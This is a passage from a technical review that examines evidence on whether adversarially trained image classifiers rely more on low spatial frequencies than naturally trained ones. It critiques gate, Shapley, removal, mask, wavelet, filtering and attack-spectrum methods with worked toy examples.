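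In another experiment the attacker also tried to mislead the classifier that chooses the expert. For the $\ell_\infty$ attack the classifier's accuracy dropped almost to zero, so nearly all images went through masks meant for a different group, yet robust accuracy did not fall. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attack loses strength when it has to imitate another group's spectrum, and that the attacker searches less effectively when pursuing two goals at once. A simpler explanation, that it matters little which mask an image passes through, fits the result equally well. The paper shows none of the learned masks, so readers can't check how different they are.

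### The missing natural twin

One would need to train the same gated network both naturally and adversarially, and compare the gate values, to learn from them what adversarial training changes. We found no study that makes this comparison. Neither Bu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report gate values for a naturally trained version of their network. Xu and colleagues used only natural training, and Xie and colleagues report no masks for either kind of training.

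Both robustness papers compare natural and robust models, but by other means. Bu and colleagues measured the high-frequency content of the feature maps in two ResNet-18 networks without gates, one natural and one robust. This content grew with depth in both networks and was lower overall in the robust one. They also added random noise to the input images and varied the noise's high-frequency content. As that content increased, errors rose a lot in the natural model and much less in the robust one. Noise of very low frequency affected both about equally.

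Zhang and colleagues kept a growing share of each image's frequency components, starting from the lowest, and recorded accuracy at several attack strengths. On clean images, the natural model's accuracy kept rising as they added components. On attacked images, it rose at first and then fell sharply as they added the higher frequencies, which contained most of the perturbation. The robust model's accuracy levelled off early. They also compared the models' confidence on the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of an image. The natural model was confident on either part of a clean image, while the robust model was confident mainly on the low-frequency part. The evidence for the "low-frequency bias" that HFDR is supposed to correct therefore comes from how whole networks behave on filtered images, without the use of a gate.

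Training FPCM naturally would not give a clear comparison, because its formula keeps $\alpha$ at or above 0.5 however the network is trained. Even a strong preference for high frequencies would appear only as values close to 0.5. The comparison needs a gate that can move to either side of neutral, such as an $\alpha$ that can take any value from 0 to 1, with the same starting value in both networks and no penalty that sets the average. It also needs several training runs of each kind to show how much the gates vary by chance.

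The nearest existing comparison, *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (2022), fitted masks of frequency weights to the inputs of a naturally trained network and a robust one only after both had been trained. The robust network's masks had more of their energy at low frequencies.

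## What do frequency scores computed after training show?

Scores computed from outside a finished network have one clear advantage over gates, because the same procedure works on a natural model and a robust one. But different procedures can give different scores for the same network. Suppose an image has only two frequency bands, and a classifier's output for the correct class is 0 with neither band, 0.8 with the low band only, 0.7 with the high band only and 1.0 with both. Adding the low band when neither is present raises the output by 0.8, but removing it when both are present lowers the output by only 0.3.

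We could remove one band from the full image and record how much the output drops. Removing the low band lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.7, a score of 0.3, and removing the high band gives a score of 0.2. The two scores add up to only half the output because each band can largely make up for the loss of the other.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages a band's contribution over every order in which the bands can be added. The low band contributes 0.8 if added first and 0.3 if added second, so its value is 0.55. The high band contributes 0.7 if added first and 0.2 if added second, so its value is 0.45. The two values sum to the full output of 1.0.

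We could also look for the smallest mask that keeps the output at 0.8, which contains only the low band. The high band gets a weight of zero, although the classifier does nearly as well with the high band as with the low one.

A second hypothetical classifier, B, needs both bands. It outputs 0 with neither band, 0.2 with only the low band, 0.1 with only the high band and 1.0 with both.

| Measure (low band / high band) | Classifier A | Classifier B |
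|---|---|---|
| Output with the band alone | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Drop on removing the band | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| Place in the smallest mask that keeps 0.8 | in / out | in / in |

The two bands have the same Shapley values in both classifiers, although one classifier works with either band alone and the other needs both. Researchers have applied all three procedures to naturally trained and robust models.

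### Removing one frequency at a time

Wang and colleagues call their removal score Occluded Frequency. For component $i$ of an image $x$ and a class $c$, it is

$$O_i = f^c(x) - f^c\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(H(i))\right).$$

Here $f^c$ is the class's logit, its score before the network converts scores to probabilities. $H(i)$ is the image's spectrum with component $i$ replaced by a baseline such as zero, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the spectrum back into an image. In practice, the method removes all cosine components of the same frequency at once.

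The scores were computed on CIFAR-10 for a naturally trained ResNet-50 and for robust versions trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, then averaged within each class. The lowest frequency had the highest score in every model. The robust models' scores were concentrated at low frequencies and close to zero at middle and high ones, while the natural model had a larger share of its total at higher frequencies.

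The lowest frequency's top score is little evidence that a model uses shapes or outlines, because the lowest component is the mean brightness, and setting it to zero produces a picture unlike any in the training set. The heights of the curves are also hard to compare between models, because rescaling all of a network's logits rescales its Occluded Frequency scores without changing its decisions. It is safer to compare how each model's total score is divided among the frequencies, and that comparison still supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion.

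They looked for support in a second experiment, in which they adjusted a randomly chosen picture until a network's internal representation of it matched that of a given test image. The differences they plotted were mostly at low frequencies for a robust network and mostly at middle frequencies for a natural one. They conclude that the robust network ties its labels to low frequencies.

However, the paper is unclear about which two images it compares. According to the figure's caption, the comparison is with the starting image, so the plot would show which frequencies had to change to produce a match. According to the text, the comparison is with the test image, so a large difference at low frequencies would mean that the robust network's representation leaves those frequencies unconstrained, which is nearly the opposite conclusion.

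### A bound that holds at every frequency

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why attackers should prefer high frequencies. It uses the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all $d$ pixels. Their Proposition 1 states that for an image $x$ and an altered image $x'$,

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_1 \ge |X_0 - X'_0|,$$

where $X_0$ is the lowest component. They reason that changing the lowest frequency raises this minimum distance while changing a high frequency does not, so an attacker who wants to keep the distance small should alter high frequencies.

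The proposition is true, but the same bound holds for every frequency $k$. If $\delta = x - x'$, then

$$|X_k - X'_k| = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{d-1} \delta_n e^{-j2\pi kn/d}\right| \le \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} |\delta_n|\left|e^{-j2\pi kn/d}\right| = \lVert \delta \rVert_1.$$

The inequality follows from the triangle inequality, and the last step holds because each of these exponentials has absolute value 1. Proposition 1 is the case $k = 0$. A change to a high frequency raises the bound for that frequency but does not change the bound for the lowest frequency.

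For example, brightening every pixel in the four-pixel row (7, 3, 3, 3) by 1 gives (8, 4, 4, 4), while adding a fast wave of amplitude 1 gives (8, 2, 4, 2). Each change moves one entry of the transform by 4. Both have an $\ell_1$ size of 4, and their sizes are also equal in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. The distance measure therefore can't explain why attackers would prefer high frequencies, so any such preference must come from the network or the photographs.

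Wang and colleagues' attack measurements don't settle the matter either. They attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images with four methods and divided the change in each cosine coefficient by the coefficient's original size. The ratio was large at middle and high frequencies and very small at low ones. But photographs have small coefficients at high frequencies, so noise spread evenly over the spectrum would produce a similar pattern. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) offer this explanation for a related measurement in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*. They found that the ratio of image energy to perturbation energy fell with frequency for several attacks and also for white noise.

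### Sharing the credit among components

Chen, Ren and Yan (2022), in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed Shapley values for individual frequency components. They always leave the mean brightness in the image and treat every other component as a player in a game. For a set $S$ of components, $f(S)$ is the network's output for the correct class on an image rebuilt from the mean and those components alone. The value of the set is $V(S) = f(S) - f(\emptyset)$, and component $i$ receives

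$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\left[V(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(P_i^\pi)\right].$$

$\Pi$ is the set of all orders in which the components could be added, and $P_i^\pi$ contains those added before $i$ in order $\pi$. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,023 components besides the mean, far too many to try every order, so the method uses a random sample of orders.

They compared a natural and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using clean images and images altered by 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the natural model, low frequencies had clearly positive values on clean images, and high frequencies averaged nearly zero. On attacked images, the high-frequency average became strongly negative. In the robust model, low frequencies had high positive values and high frequencies averaged nearly zero on both kinds of image.

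The negative values need careful reading because Shapley values always add up to $V$ of the complete image. Here that total is the output for the correct class minus the output for an image with only its mean brightness. A successful attack lowers the output for the correct class, so some of the values must fall. The experiment shows that they fall at high frequencies.

Chen, Ren and Yan describe the natural model's behaviour on clean images in two incompatible ways. They first conclude that the model barely exploits high frequencies. In the next passage, they refer to the same plot and say that high frequencies have a remarkable positive effect. They use this effect to explain why robust models lose clean accuracy, arguing that adversarial training makes them give up useful information. If the first description is right, the natural and robust models behave much alike on clean images and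 differ mainly under attack, and this plot doesn't support the explanation.

### Used or only vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues conclude that naturally trained models rely on middle and high frequencies, but the average Shapley value of high frequencies on clean images is close to zero. Several differences between the two procedures could explain the conflict.

High frequencies can matter a great deal in each picture even if their average score over a dataset is near zero, because large positive and negative values cancel. Chen, Ren and Yan counted a component as strongly positive or negative if its absolute value exceeded a fifth of the largest at the same frequency. At every frequency, at least a tenth of the components were strongly positive and at least a tenth strongly negative. The pattern also changed from image to image. In an ImageNet photograph of a goldfish, the components that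 helped the network were mostly low-frequency, and those that hurt it were middle- and high-frequency. In a photograph of a shark, the helpful components contained mainly the animal's outline, which is high-frequency information.

The two papers also count components differently. The Shapley curve plots an average per component, while Occluded Frequency removes a whole group. In a 32 × 32 spectrum, the square ring 15 steps from the centre has 120 entries and the innermost ring has 8. If each outer component contributed only a fifteenth as much as each inner one, both rings would contribute the same total, but the Shapley curve would look almost flat at the outer end.

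The two methods also differ in how much of the rest of the image is present. Occluded Frequency removes one frequency from a complete image, while Shapley sampling adds a component to an image that lacks, on average, half of the others. A naturally trained model may fail altogether on such incomplete images, and then adding one high-frequency component can't help it much.

The natural model can be vulnerable at high frequencies even if it gets nothing from them on clean images. For example, suppose a classifier's output is the amplitude of the slow wave plus five times the amplitude of the fast wave. The row (6, 4, 2, 4) has a slow wave of amplitude 2 and no fast wave, so the output is 2. The fast wave scores zero under both removal and Shapley because there is nothing to remove. If an attacker adds a fast wave of amplitude −0.5, which changes each pixel by only half a step, the output drops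 to −0.5. The fast wave now scores −2.5, although the classifier's weight on it is still 5.

For a linear classifier like this one, both scores equal the weight on a component times the amount of it in the image. Photographs contain little at high frequencies, so a natural model can have large weights there and still get scores near zero on clean images. This would explain why the natural model's high-frequency Shapley scores are near zero without an attack and strongly negative under one. The robust model behaves as if its high-frequency weights were small. Neither pattern shows that the natural model needs high frequencies to classify ordinary photographs.

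Chen, Ren and Yan also tested vulnerability more directly by adding only part of an attack to the image. The high-frequency part, above 60% of the maximum frequency, caused more errors in the natural model than the low-frequency part, below 40%. This comparison favours the high band because it has roughly two to four times as many components, depending on how one measures distance in a square spectrum. They also split the attack by the sign of the Shapley values. The part on components with positive values caused almost as many errors as the whole attack, while the part on components with negative values caused far fewer. An attacker therefore gains most by changing the components that support a correct answer, at least in this natural model.

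For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they averaged the absolute Shapley values of the natural model's components above 70% of the maximum frequency. They compared this average with the robust model's accuracy on attacked images of the same class and found a correlation of −0.8765. The robust model tended to do worse on classes where high frequencies mattered more to the natural model, whether positively or negatively.

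With only ten classes, the usual 95% confidence interval for this correlation is wide, from about −0.97 to −0.55. The classes also fall into two groups. Vehicles tend to have high robust accuracy, and animals other than horses tend to have low robust accuracy. Any other difference between these groups, such as how closely the classes within each group resemble one another, could produce a similar correlation. Chen, Ren and Yan present a causal link between high frequencies and poor robust accuracy only as a conjecture.

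### The smallest mask that keeps the answer

*Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* takes the third approach. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues freeze a trained network $\Phi$ and multiply each frequency of its input by a learnable weight. If $\bar{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(M \odot \mathcal{F}x)$ is the filtered image, the mask $M$ is the solution of

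$$\min_M \sum_{x}\left[L(\Phi(\bar{x}), y) - L(\Phi(x), y)\right]^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1.$$

The first term keeps the loss on the filtered images close to the loss on the originals. The second penalizes every unit of weight, which drives the weights of unneeded frequencies towards zero. The penalty per unit is the same at every frequency, but a unit of weight lets through far more energy at low frequencies, so any mask is likely to give them somewhat more weight. The difference between two networks' masks is therefore more informative than either mask alone.

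Karantzas and colleagues used 6,644 greyscale images from five ImageNet classes, 4,710 for training and 1,934 for validation. Their main network was a VGG11, an older convolutional design, and a ResNet-18 gave similar results. They fitted one mask to the whole validation set for each trained network. The masks reduced accuracy only slightly, from 89.56% to 89.20% for the naturally trained network and from 79.62% to 78.97% for the robust one. These accuracies are for clean images, so the robust network's mask shows which frequencies preserve its clean accuracy. The frequencies that help it withstand an attack could be different.

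The robust network's shift towards low frequencies was stronger for waves of some orientations than for others. A single curve from low to high frequency, like the ones in the removal and Shapley studies, can't show this because it averages over all orientations.

Other changes to training can also shift the mask towards low frequencies. Karantzas and colleagues trained three more networks, one each on randomly resized, moved and rotated images. Resizing shifted the mask towards low frequencies, rotation shifted it towards high ones, and moving the images had a mixed effect. They trained one network of each kind. They checked that fitting a mask repeatedly gives a stable result, but they did not report how much the masks of two natural networks differ when only the random starting weights change. Part of the gap between the natural and the robust mask could come from differences in those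 weights.

They also fitted a separate mask to each image that the natural network classified correctly. These masks kept very few frequencies. The network still classified every filtered image correctly, but people could no longer recognise the pictures, which looked like patches of texture. The complementary masks keep only the frequencies that the first masks had set to practically zero. Pictures filtered with these remained recognisable to people, but the network's accuracy fell to 54.4%.

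Karantzas and colleagues infer that the selected frequencies are both sufficient and necessary. But the network classified more than half of the images correctly without those frequencies, whereas guessing among five classes would be right only about 20% of the time. Similarly, the smallest mask for Classifier A in the toy case leaves out a band that is almost sufficient on its own.

The single-image masks may also add information about the class, because the fitting procedure uses the correct label and can adjust a separate weight for every frequency. A linear classifier trained only on the masks correctly classified 83.87% of the masks held back for testing, compared with 16.42% when the labels were shuffled. Karantzas and colleagues take this as evidence that each class has its own essential frequencies, but it could equally mean that a mask imprints a pattern typical of the class on any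 image it filters.

The second reading affects another of their results. They took attacked images that the natural network had all misclassified and filtered them with the masks fitted to the clean versions. The network then classified 58.83% correctly, which they regard as strong evidence that the attack works mostly through frequencies outside the mask. But a mask that pushes any image towards the correct class would have a similar effect. One could check this by applying masks from one class to images of another and counting how often the network predicts the mask's class, but the paper does not report this test.

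The robust network's single-image masks, fitted to attacked images, were compared with the natural network's masks for clean images. The robust network's masks more often had the greater energy at low frequencies. Since both the network and the images changed, this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from adversarial training.

### Newer methods and the models they cover

Several methods published since 2023 also score frequencies or frequency bands, but only some of them have results for robust models. I-ASIDE, by Luo and colleagues, computes Shapley values for just eight bands. Eight bands have only 256 possible combinations, so the method can try them all and needs no random orders. The value of a set of bands is the average log-probability that the network gives the correct class, minus the same average with every band missing. Luo and colleagues ran the method on 200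 images with many networks trained on ImageNet. They also included networks with random weights as a control. Scores were spread evenly over the bands for the random networks but unevenly for the trained ones, so the uneven pattern comes from training and not from the procedure alone.

They also combined the eight values into one number that weights low bands more heavily, and found that it correlated with robustness to noise, blur and two gradient attacks. But they chose the rate at which the weights fall from one band to the next because it gave the best correlation with robustness. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so the correlation describes differences among naturally trained models.

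Fast Fourier Correlation, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, is much cheaper to compute. It adjusts the image by a few steps of gradient descent to lower the network's loss, then compares the spectrum $F_{X'}$ of the result with the original spectrum $F_X$. The score of a component is

$$A = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}\left(F_X \overline{F_{X'}}\right)}{|F_X|} - |F_X|.$$

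Keeping only the top 4% of components preserved the decision of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) for 80% of ImageNet images. A ResNet-50 needed the top 15%.

The photographs themselves may strongly influence these percentages. If gradient descent leaves a component unchanged, the formula reduces to $|F_X|$, the component's amplitude. Strong components therefore start with a high score whatever the network does, and in photographs these are mostly low-frequency. Liu and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on signal energy alone, using a CIFAR-10 test that rewards a ranking for separating influential components from unimportant ones. Their method scored 6.59 and the energy ranking 6.34 for a ResNet-18, and 6.76 and 6.26 for a VGG16. They did not test adversarially trained models. If an adversarially trained model were compared with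 a naturally trained one, the amplitude term would be the same for both, so any difference would have to come from the changes made by gradient descent.

Liu and colleagues argue that frequencies are better suited to removal tests than pixels, because setting a wave's power to zero deletes the wave, while setting a pixel to zero leaves a black pixel. Algebraically, though, both operations remove one term from a sum. Zero is a more neutral value for a wave, which swings equally to either side of it, than black is for a pixel, but that doesn't make the filtered picture familiar to the network. Luo and colleagues tried replacing a missing band with zeros, random noise or the same band from another image, and all three gave rather similar scores for the two networks they show.

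*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses frequencies to map the pixels that are important to a network. The method perturbs the low and high bands of an image separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and combines the network's gradients on the perturbed copies into a map. A map scores higher if the network's confidence rises faster as pixels are revealed in order of importance. On five ImageNet architectures, the best $\alpha$ scored 19–36% higher than the worst, and on two of the five it favoured the high band. The $\alpha$ that produces the best map need not match how much the network itself relies on each band. The comparison is between architectures, not between natural and adversarial training.

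Two related methods do have results for robust models. Both use wavelets, which are short waves confined to one part of the picture, so a wavelet score has a position as well as a scale. Coarse scales correspond to low frequencies and fine scales to high ones, and each scale covers about one octave. In *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) lay a grid of 28 × 28 cells over an image's wavelet transform and dim the cells at random many times. A cell's score is the share of the variation in the network's output that it causes, alone or in combination with other cells. Adversarially trained models, and models made more robust by other kinds of training, had a larger share of their total score at coarse scales than naturally trained models did. The scales ranked in the same order of importance in all three groups, much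 as the lowest frequency ranked first in all of Wang and colleagues' models.

The later method, by Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, replaces the random dimming with gradients. If $z$ contains the wavelet coefficients of the image, $z_0$ is a baseline, usually zero, and $\mathcal{W}^{-1}$ turns coefficients back into an image, the scores are

$$\gamma = (z - z_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\left(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z_0 + \alpha(z - z_0))\right)}{\partial z}\, d\alpha.$$

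With a zero baseline, each coefficient's score is its value times the network's average sensitivity to it as the image is scaled up from zero. Like the linear classifier's scores above, this score depends on both how much of a component the image contains and how sensitive the network is to it, so a low score at fine scales doesn't rule out vulnerability there.

They summed the scores at each scale for 1,000 ImageNet explanations and compared a natural ResNet with three robust ones, each trained with a different adversarial method. The natural network had a larger share of its total at fine scales than any of the robust ones. This extends the finding to ImageNet and to a gradient-based score. Wang and colleagues had avoided gradients because tiny changes to an image can alter gradient-based scores considerably. This is a particular concern when only some of the models have been trained to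 resist such changes.

Both wavelet papers treat the low-frequency preference of robust models as established and present their agreement with it as a sign that their methods work. If a method had found the opposite, its developers might have thought it faulty and not published it. The two papers' results agree with the three earlier procedures on the direction of the difference, but they are weaker confirmation than two tests whose designers did not expect a particular answer.

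## Does the difference hold across datasets, attacks and architectures?

The gates and scores described so far require either a specially built network or a separate scoring procedure. Researchers have applied two simpler measures to many more datasets and architectures, because these require only a trained network, some test images and an ordinary filter or attack. The first is the network's accuracy as a filter lets through more and more of the spectrum, which depends on the frequencies the network needs to recognise an image. The second is the frequency content of the perturbations that fool the network, which depends on the frequencies where small changes most easily cause errors. The two measures can therefore give conflicting results for the same network.

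### Accuracy as the filter widens

Researchers draw the first kind of curve by passing the test images through a low-pass filter, widening it step by step, and recording the accuracy at each width. They infer that the network uses high frequencies if accuracy keeps rising up to the full width, and that it doesn't if accuracy levels off early. This inference assumes that the network doesn't fail merely because blurred images differ from its training images.

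Huang and colleagues (2023) drew these curves for a naturally trained and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent, with the naturally trained network first.

| Dataset | Half the full width | Five eighths | Three quarters | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.71 / 78.63 | 80.58 / 80.71 | 90.31 / 81.41 | 94.43 / 81.98 |
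| CIFAR-100 | 45.46 / 50.27 | 62.34 / 52.56 | 69.24 / 53.42 | 74.95 / 54.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.42 / 32.18 | 33.61 / 38.12 | 48.50 / 42.57 | 60.48 / 46.64 |

With a half-width low-pass filter, the robust network is more accurate on all three datasets, but with a three-quarter-width filter, the naturally trained network is. A study that used only one filter could therefore find either network more accurate.

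Huang and colleagues also note that the robust network's accuracy on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images is close to the natural network's accuracy on images filtered at five eighths of the width. They conclude that the robust network is less accurate because it underuses high frequencies. But two networks can have the same accuracy and misclassify different images, so the similar accuracy doesn't establish the cause.

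Raw accuracies reflect both a network's frequency reliance and its overall accuracy. One way to separate the two is to divide each curve by the network's clean accuracy. At half width on CIFAR-10, the natural network keeps 49% of its clean accuracy and the robust one keeps 96%. On Tiny ImageNet, they keep 30% and 69%. The robust network keeps a larger share at every width that Huang and colleagues tested, on all three datasets.

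Dividing a network's accuracy on filtered images by its accuracy on unfiltered ones introduces its own bias, because each network is scored only on the images it classifies correctly without the filter. Suppose that out of 100 images, 80 are recognisable even when blurred and 15 need fine detail. A natural network classifies all 95 correctly and a robust one only the 80. When the images are blurred, both classify the same 80 correctly. The robust network has kept 100% of its accuracy and the natural one 84%, although they behave identically on every image that both could classify before blurring.

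On CIFAR-10, the choice of images can't explain the whole gap at half width. The two clean accuracies add up to 176.41%, so both networks must be right on at least 76.41% of the unfiltered images. At half width, the natural network is right on 46.71% of all images, so it is still right on at most 61% of those shared images. The robust network is wrong on 21.37% of all images, so it is still right on at least 72% of the shared ones. At five eighths of the width, the choice of images could explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the clean accuracies are too low for this calculation to settle the question at any width.

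Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, turned the normalised curve into a single number and computed it for 14 architectures on ImageNet. For each image that a network classifies correctly, they widen a low-pass filter until the answer is right, and they record that width as the minimum cut-off $f_c$. The network's frequency bias is the average over the $N'$ correctly classified images:

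$$f_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'} \min f_c(x_i).$$

If an image stays correctly classified once the filter is wide enough, this average equals the area above the normalised curve. A lower value means the network needs less of the spectrum.

Adversarial training lowered the value in both convolutional networks and transformers. It fell from 32.1 to 22.8 for a ResNet-50, from 28.5 to 21.3 for the vision transformer ViT-B, and from 30.5 to 21.6 for Swin-S, a transformer that processes an image in windows. The value changed least among these families for XCiT-L, another transformer, from 28.6 to 25.7. This is the broadest evidence that robust networks can classify clean images from lower frequencies, although dividing by clean accuracy biases the measure.

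The cut-offs of adversarially and naturally trained networks overlap when the architecture varies. A Swin-L without adversarial training had a cut-off of 24.9, the same as a robust ResNet-101, so a low cut-off doesn't show that a network is robust. The benchmark's only Swin-L without adversarial training was first trained on a larger image collection, which may have lowered its cut-off. The cut-off also doesn't track how robust a network is. The robust ViT-B and XCiT-L had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack (49.7% and 49.6% at a budget of 4/255) but cut-offs of 21.3 and 25.7.

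### The spectrum of an attack

For the second measure, researchers attack a network on many images, take the Fourier transform of each perturbation, and average the results. Shao and colleagues reason that an attacker who can change an image only by a limited amount should change the components to which the network is most sensitive, so the network relies on the bands that contain much of the perturbation.

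The spectrum of an adversarial perturbation measures how sensitive the network is to changes at each frequency, which may differ from how much it uses the frequencies already in the image. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the most damaging change within an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$ is $-\epsilon w/\lVert w \rVert$, so its spectrum has the same shape as the spectrum of the weights. The removal scores in the previous section also depended on how much of each frequency component the image contains.

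Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that attacks on a natural network contained more high frequencies, while attacks on an adversarially trained one were concentrated at low frequencies. They also tested CIFAR-10 networks with random noise of fixed size, which doesn't depend on how an attack searches. The robust network made more than twice as many errors as the natural one when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, in the central three-by-three square of the spectrum, but it did far better with high-frequency noise.

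In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), who also wrote the 2023 study, attacked a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of PGD. Using 20 attack steps and a budget of 8/255, they found that the clean and attacked images differed mostly at low frequencies. They present this as a general property of adversarial examples, but their plot covers only a robust network. Together with Yin and colleagues' result for natural networks, it fits the narrower claim that attacks on robust networks favour low frequencies.

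Putting a low-pass filter of width 16 in front of the same robust network removed three quarters of the spectrum's entries but lowered clean accuracy only from 76.67% to 74.18%. Accuracy under attack rose from 43.12% to 46.12%. Some of the attack's effect must therefore have come from above the cut-off, even though most of the change lay below it. The paper does not say whether the attacks accounted for the filter, and an attacker who knew about it could probably do better.

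In the same study, the robust network's first-layer kernels, the small grids of weights that slide over the image, were visibly smoother than the natural network's. A smooth kernel passes slow variation and averages out fast variation. The accompanying frequency plot is weaker evidence, because Huang and colleagues laid each kernel's weights out in a single row before transforming them. In the first layer, each row has 27 weights, nine for each of three colours. Fast variation along the row can come from differences between colours or from the jump at the end of each line of the grid, so it need not correspond to fine detail in the image.

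They also divided the size of the mean in the first layer's output by the size of everything else in that output. During training this ratio rose from 1.01 to 2.03 in the natural network and from 1.00 to 6.36 in the robust one. "Low frequency" here means only the mean, so even the gradual darkening of a sky counts as high-frequency. The first layer also includes a learned offset, which can change the ratio without changing any wave. For example, adding 4 to every pixel in our row (7, 3, 3, 3) doubles the ratio from 2.3 to 4.6.

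Nie, Zhang and colleagues report a comparable shift in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026). They compared CLIP with FARE, a version fine-tuned on attacked images, by taking the difference between the amplitude spectra of the two models' first-layer kernels. FARE's kernels were stronger at low frequencies and about equal or weaker at high ones. Later layers could undo this preference, as they could a gate's, so the kernels alone don't establish which frequencies the whole network relies on.

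### One attack, several spectra

Whether an attack counts as low- or high-frequency depends partly on how one plots it. Suppose an image has amplitudes of 100, 10 and 1 in a low, a middle and a high band, and an attack adds waves of amplitude 3, 2 and 1 in those bands. By power, 64% of the perturbation is in the low band and 7% in the high band. But the perturbation's amplitude is only 3% of the image's in the low band and 100% in the high band. Moving the cut-off so that the middle band counts as high also raises the high-frequency share of the perturbation's power from 7% to 36%.

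Two studies of robust networks on CIFAR-10 appear to contradict each other because they measure perturbations differently. Huang and colleagues (2022) plotted the difference between clean and attacked images and found it mainly at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the ratio between attacked and clean amplitudes, which was large at high frequencies even for a robust network. Both plots can describe the same perturbation. Comparing networks by this ratio is safer, because the clean amplitudes are the same for both. In Chen and colleagues' plots, attacks on the robust network added less at high frequencies, and more at low and middle ones, than attacks on the natural network.

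Shao and colleagues add up the power in each ring of the spectrum, and outer rings contain more components. The rise towards high frequencies in their plots is therefore partly due to ring size. If a perturbation had equal power at every frequency, the top octave would still hold 75% of the power inside the largest circle that fits in the spectrum. Ring size does not explain differences between two networks plotted in the same way.

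The attack norm can also move energy between bands. An $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the gradient over four pixels is (3, 1, −1, 1), which is a mean of 1 plus a slow wave of amplitude 2, with no fast wave. A single $\ell_2$ step is proportional to the gradient, so it has no fast wave either. The $\ell_\infty$ step is proportional to (1, 1, −1, 1), whose transform is (2, 2, −2, 2). A quarter of its power is in the fast wave, which the classifier doesn't respond to.

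Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) note this leak from low to high frequencies in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, but their main results did not change when they used an $\ell_2$ attack instead. Shao and colleagues found very similar spectra with three $\ell_\infty$ budgets, an $\ell_2$ attack and a one-step attack. Their networks were trained to match brain recordings and had no adversarial training, so this result tests the measure more than the comparison between adversarially and naturally trained classifiers. The evidence so far suggests that the choice of norm distorts individual spectra but does not explain the overall pattern.

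### A reversal found only on CIFAR-10

The choice of dataset matters more. Maiya and colleagues compared natural and robust ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. They measured how strongly the network's highest logit responds to each cosine component of the perturbation, using the gradient rather than its sign. On CIFAR-10, the natural network responded most strongly to high frequencies, while the robust network responded most strongly to low ones. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, the natural network already responded mostly to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated the response further.

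They then restricted the attack to one frequency $f$ at a time, with the step

$$\delta_f = \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(D^{-1}\left(D(\nabla_x L) \odot M\right)\right),$$

where $D$ is the cosine transform and the mask $M$ keeps only the chosen frequency. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the natural network and low-frequency attacks worked best against the robust one. On the other two datasets there was no such reversal. Accuracy followed the same trend over the spectrum in both networks, and adversarial training raised it throughout.

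Maiya and colleagues also repeated Wang and colleagues' removal test, which had used only CIFAR-10. On the larger datasets, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, the naturally trained network's scores were already concentrated at low frequencies. The difference between datasets remained when they used a VGG-16 or shrank the ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images, so neither the ResNet design nor image size seems to explain it.

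Another experiment suggests why CIFAR-10 is different. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies, then tested them on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The higher frequencies of CIFAR-10 images apparently contain enough information to identify most of the classes, so a naturally trained network can rely on them.

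Their boundary between low and high frequencies is unusual, however. They number the 64 frequencies of an 8 × 8 pixel block in the zigzag order used by JPEG, and call numbers 0 to 32 low. In the standard order, that range includes the fastest purely horizontal wave the block can hold, which most other studies would call high. An 8 × 8 block also covers a larger share of a small image than of a large one, so the slowest wave in a block corresponds to 2 cycles per image on CIFAR-10 but 14 on an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide.

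Gradient plots from Maiya and colleagues show that adversarial training shifts networks towards lower frequencies on all three datasets, though from different starting points. They still conclude that it is not entirely true that adversarial training shifts a network from high to low frequencies. The shift in their plots agrees with the benchmark's lower cut-offs on ImageNet and the wavelet scores in the previous section, so the direction of the difference extends beyond CIFAR-10. The stronger claim that natural networks respond mainly to high frequencies does not.

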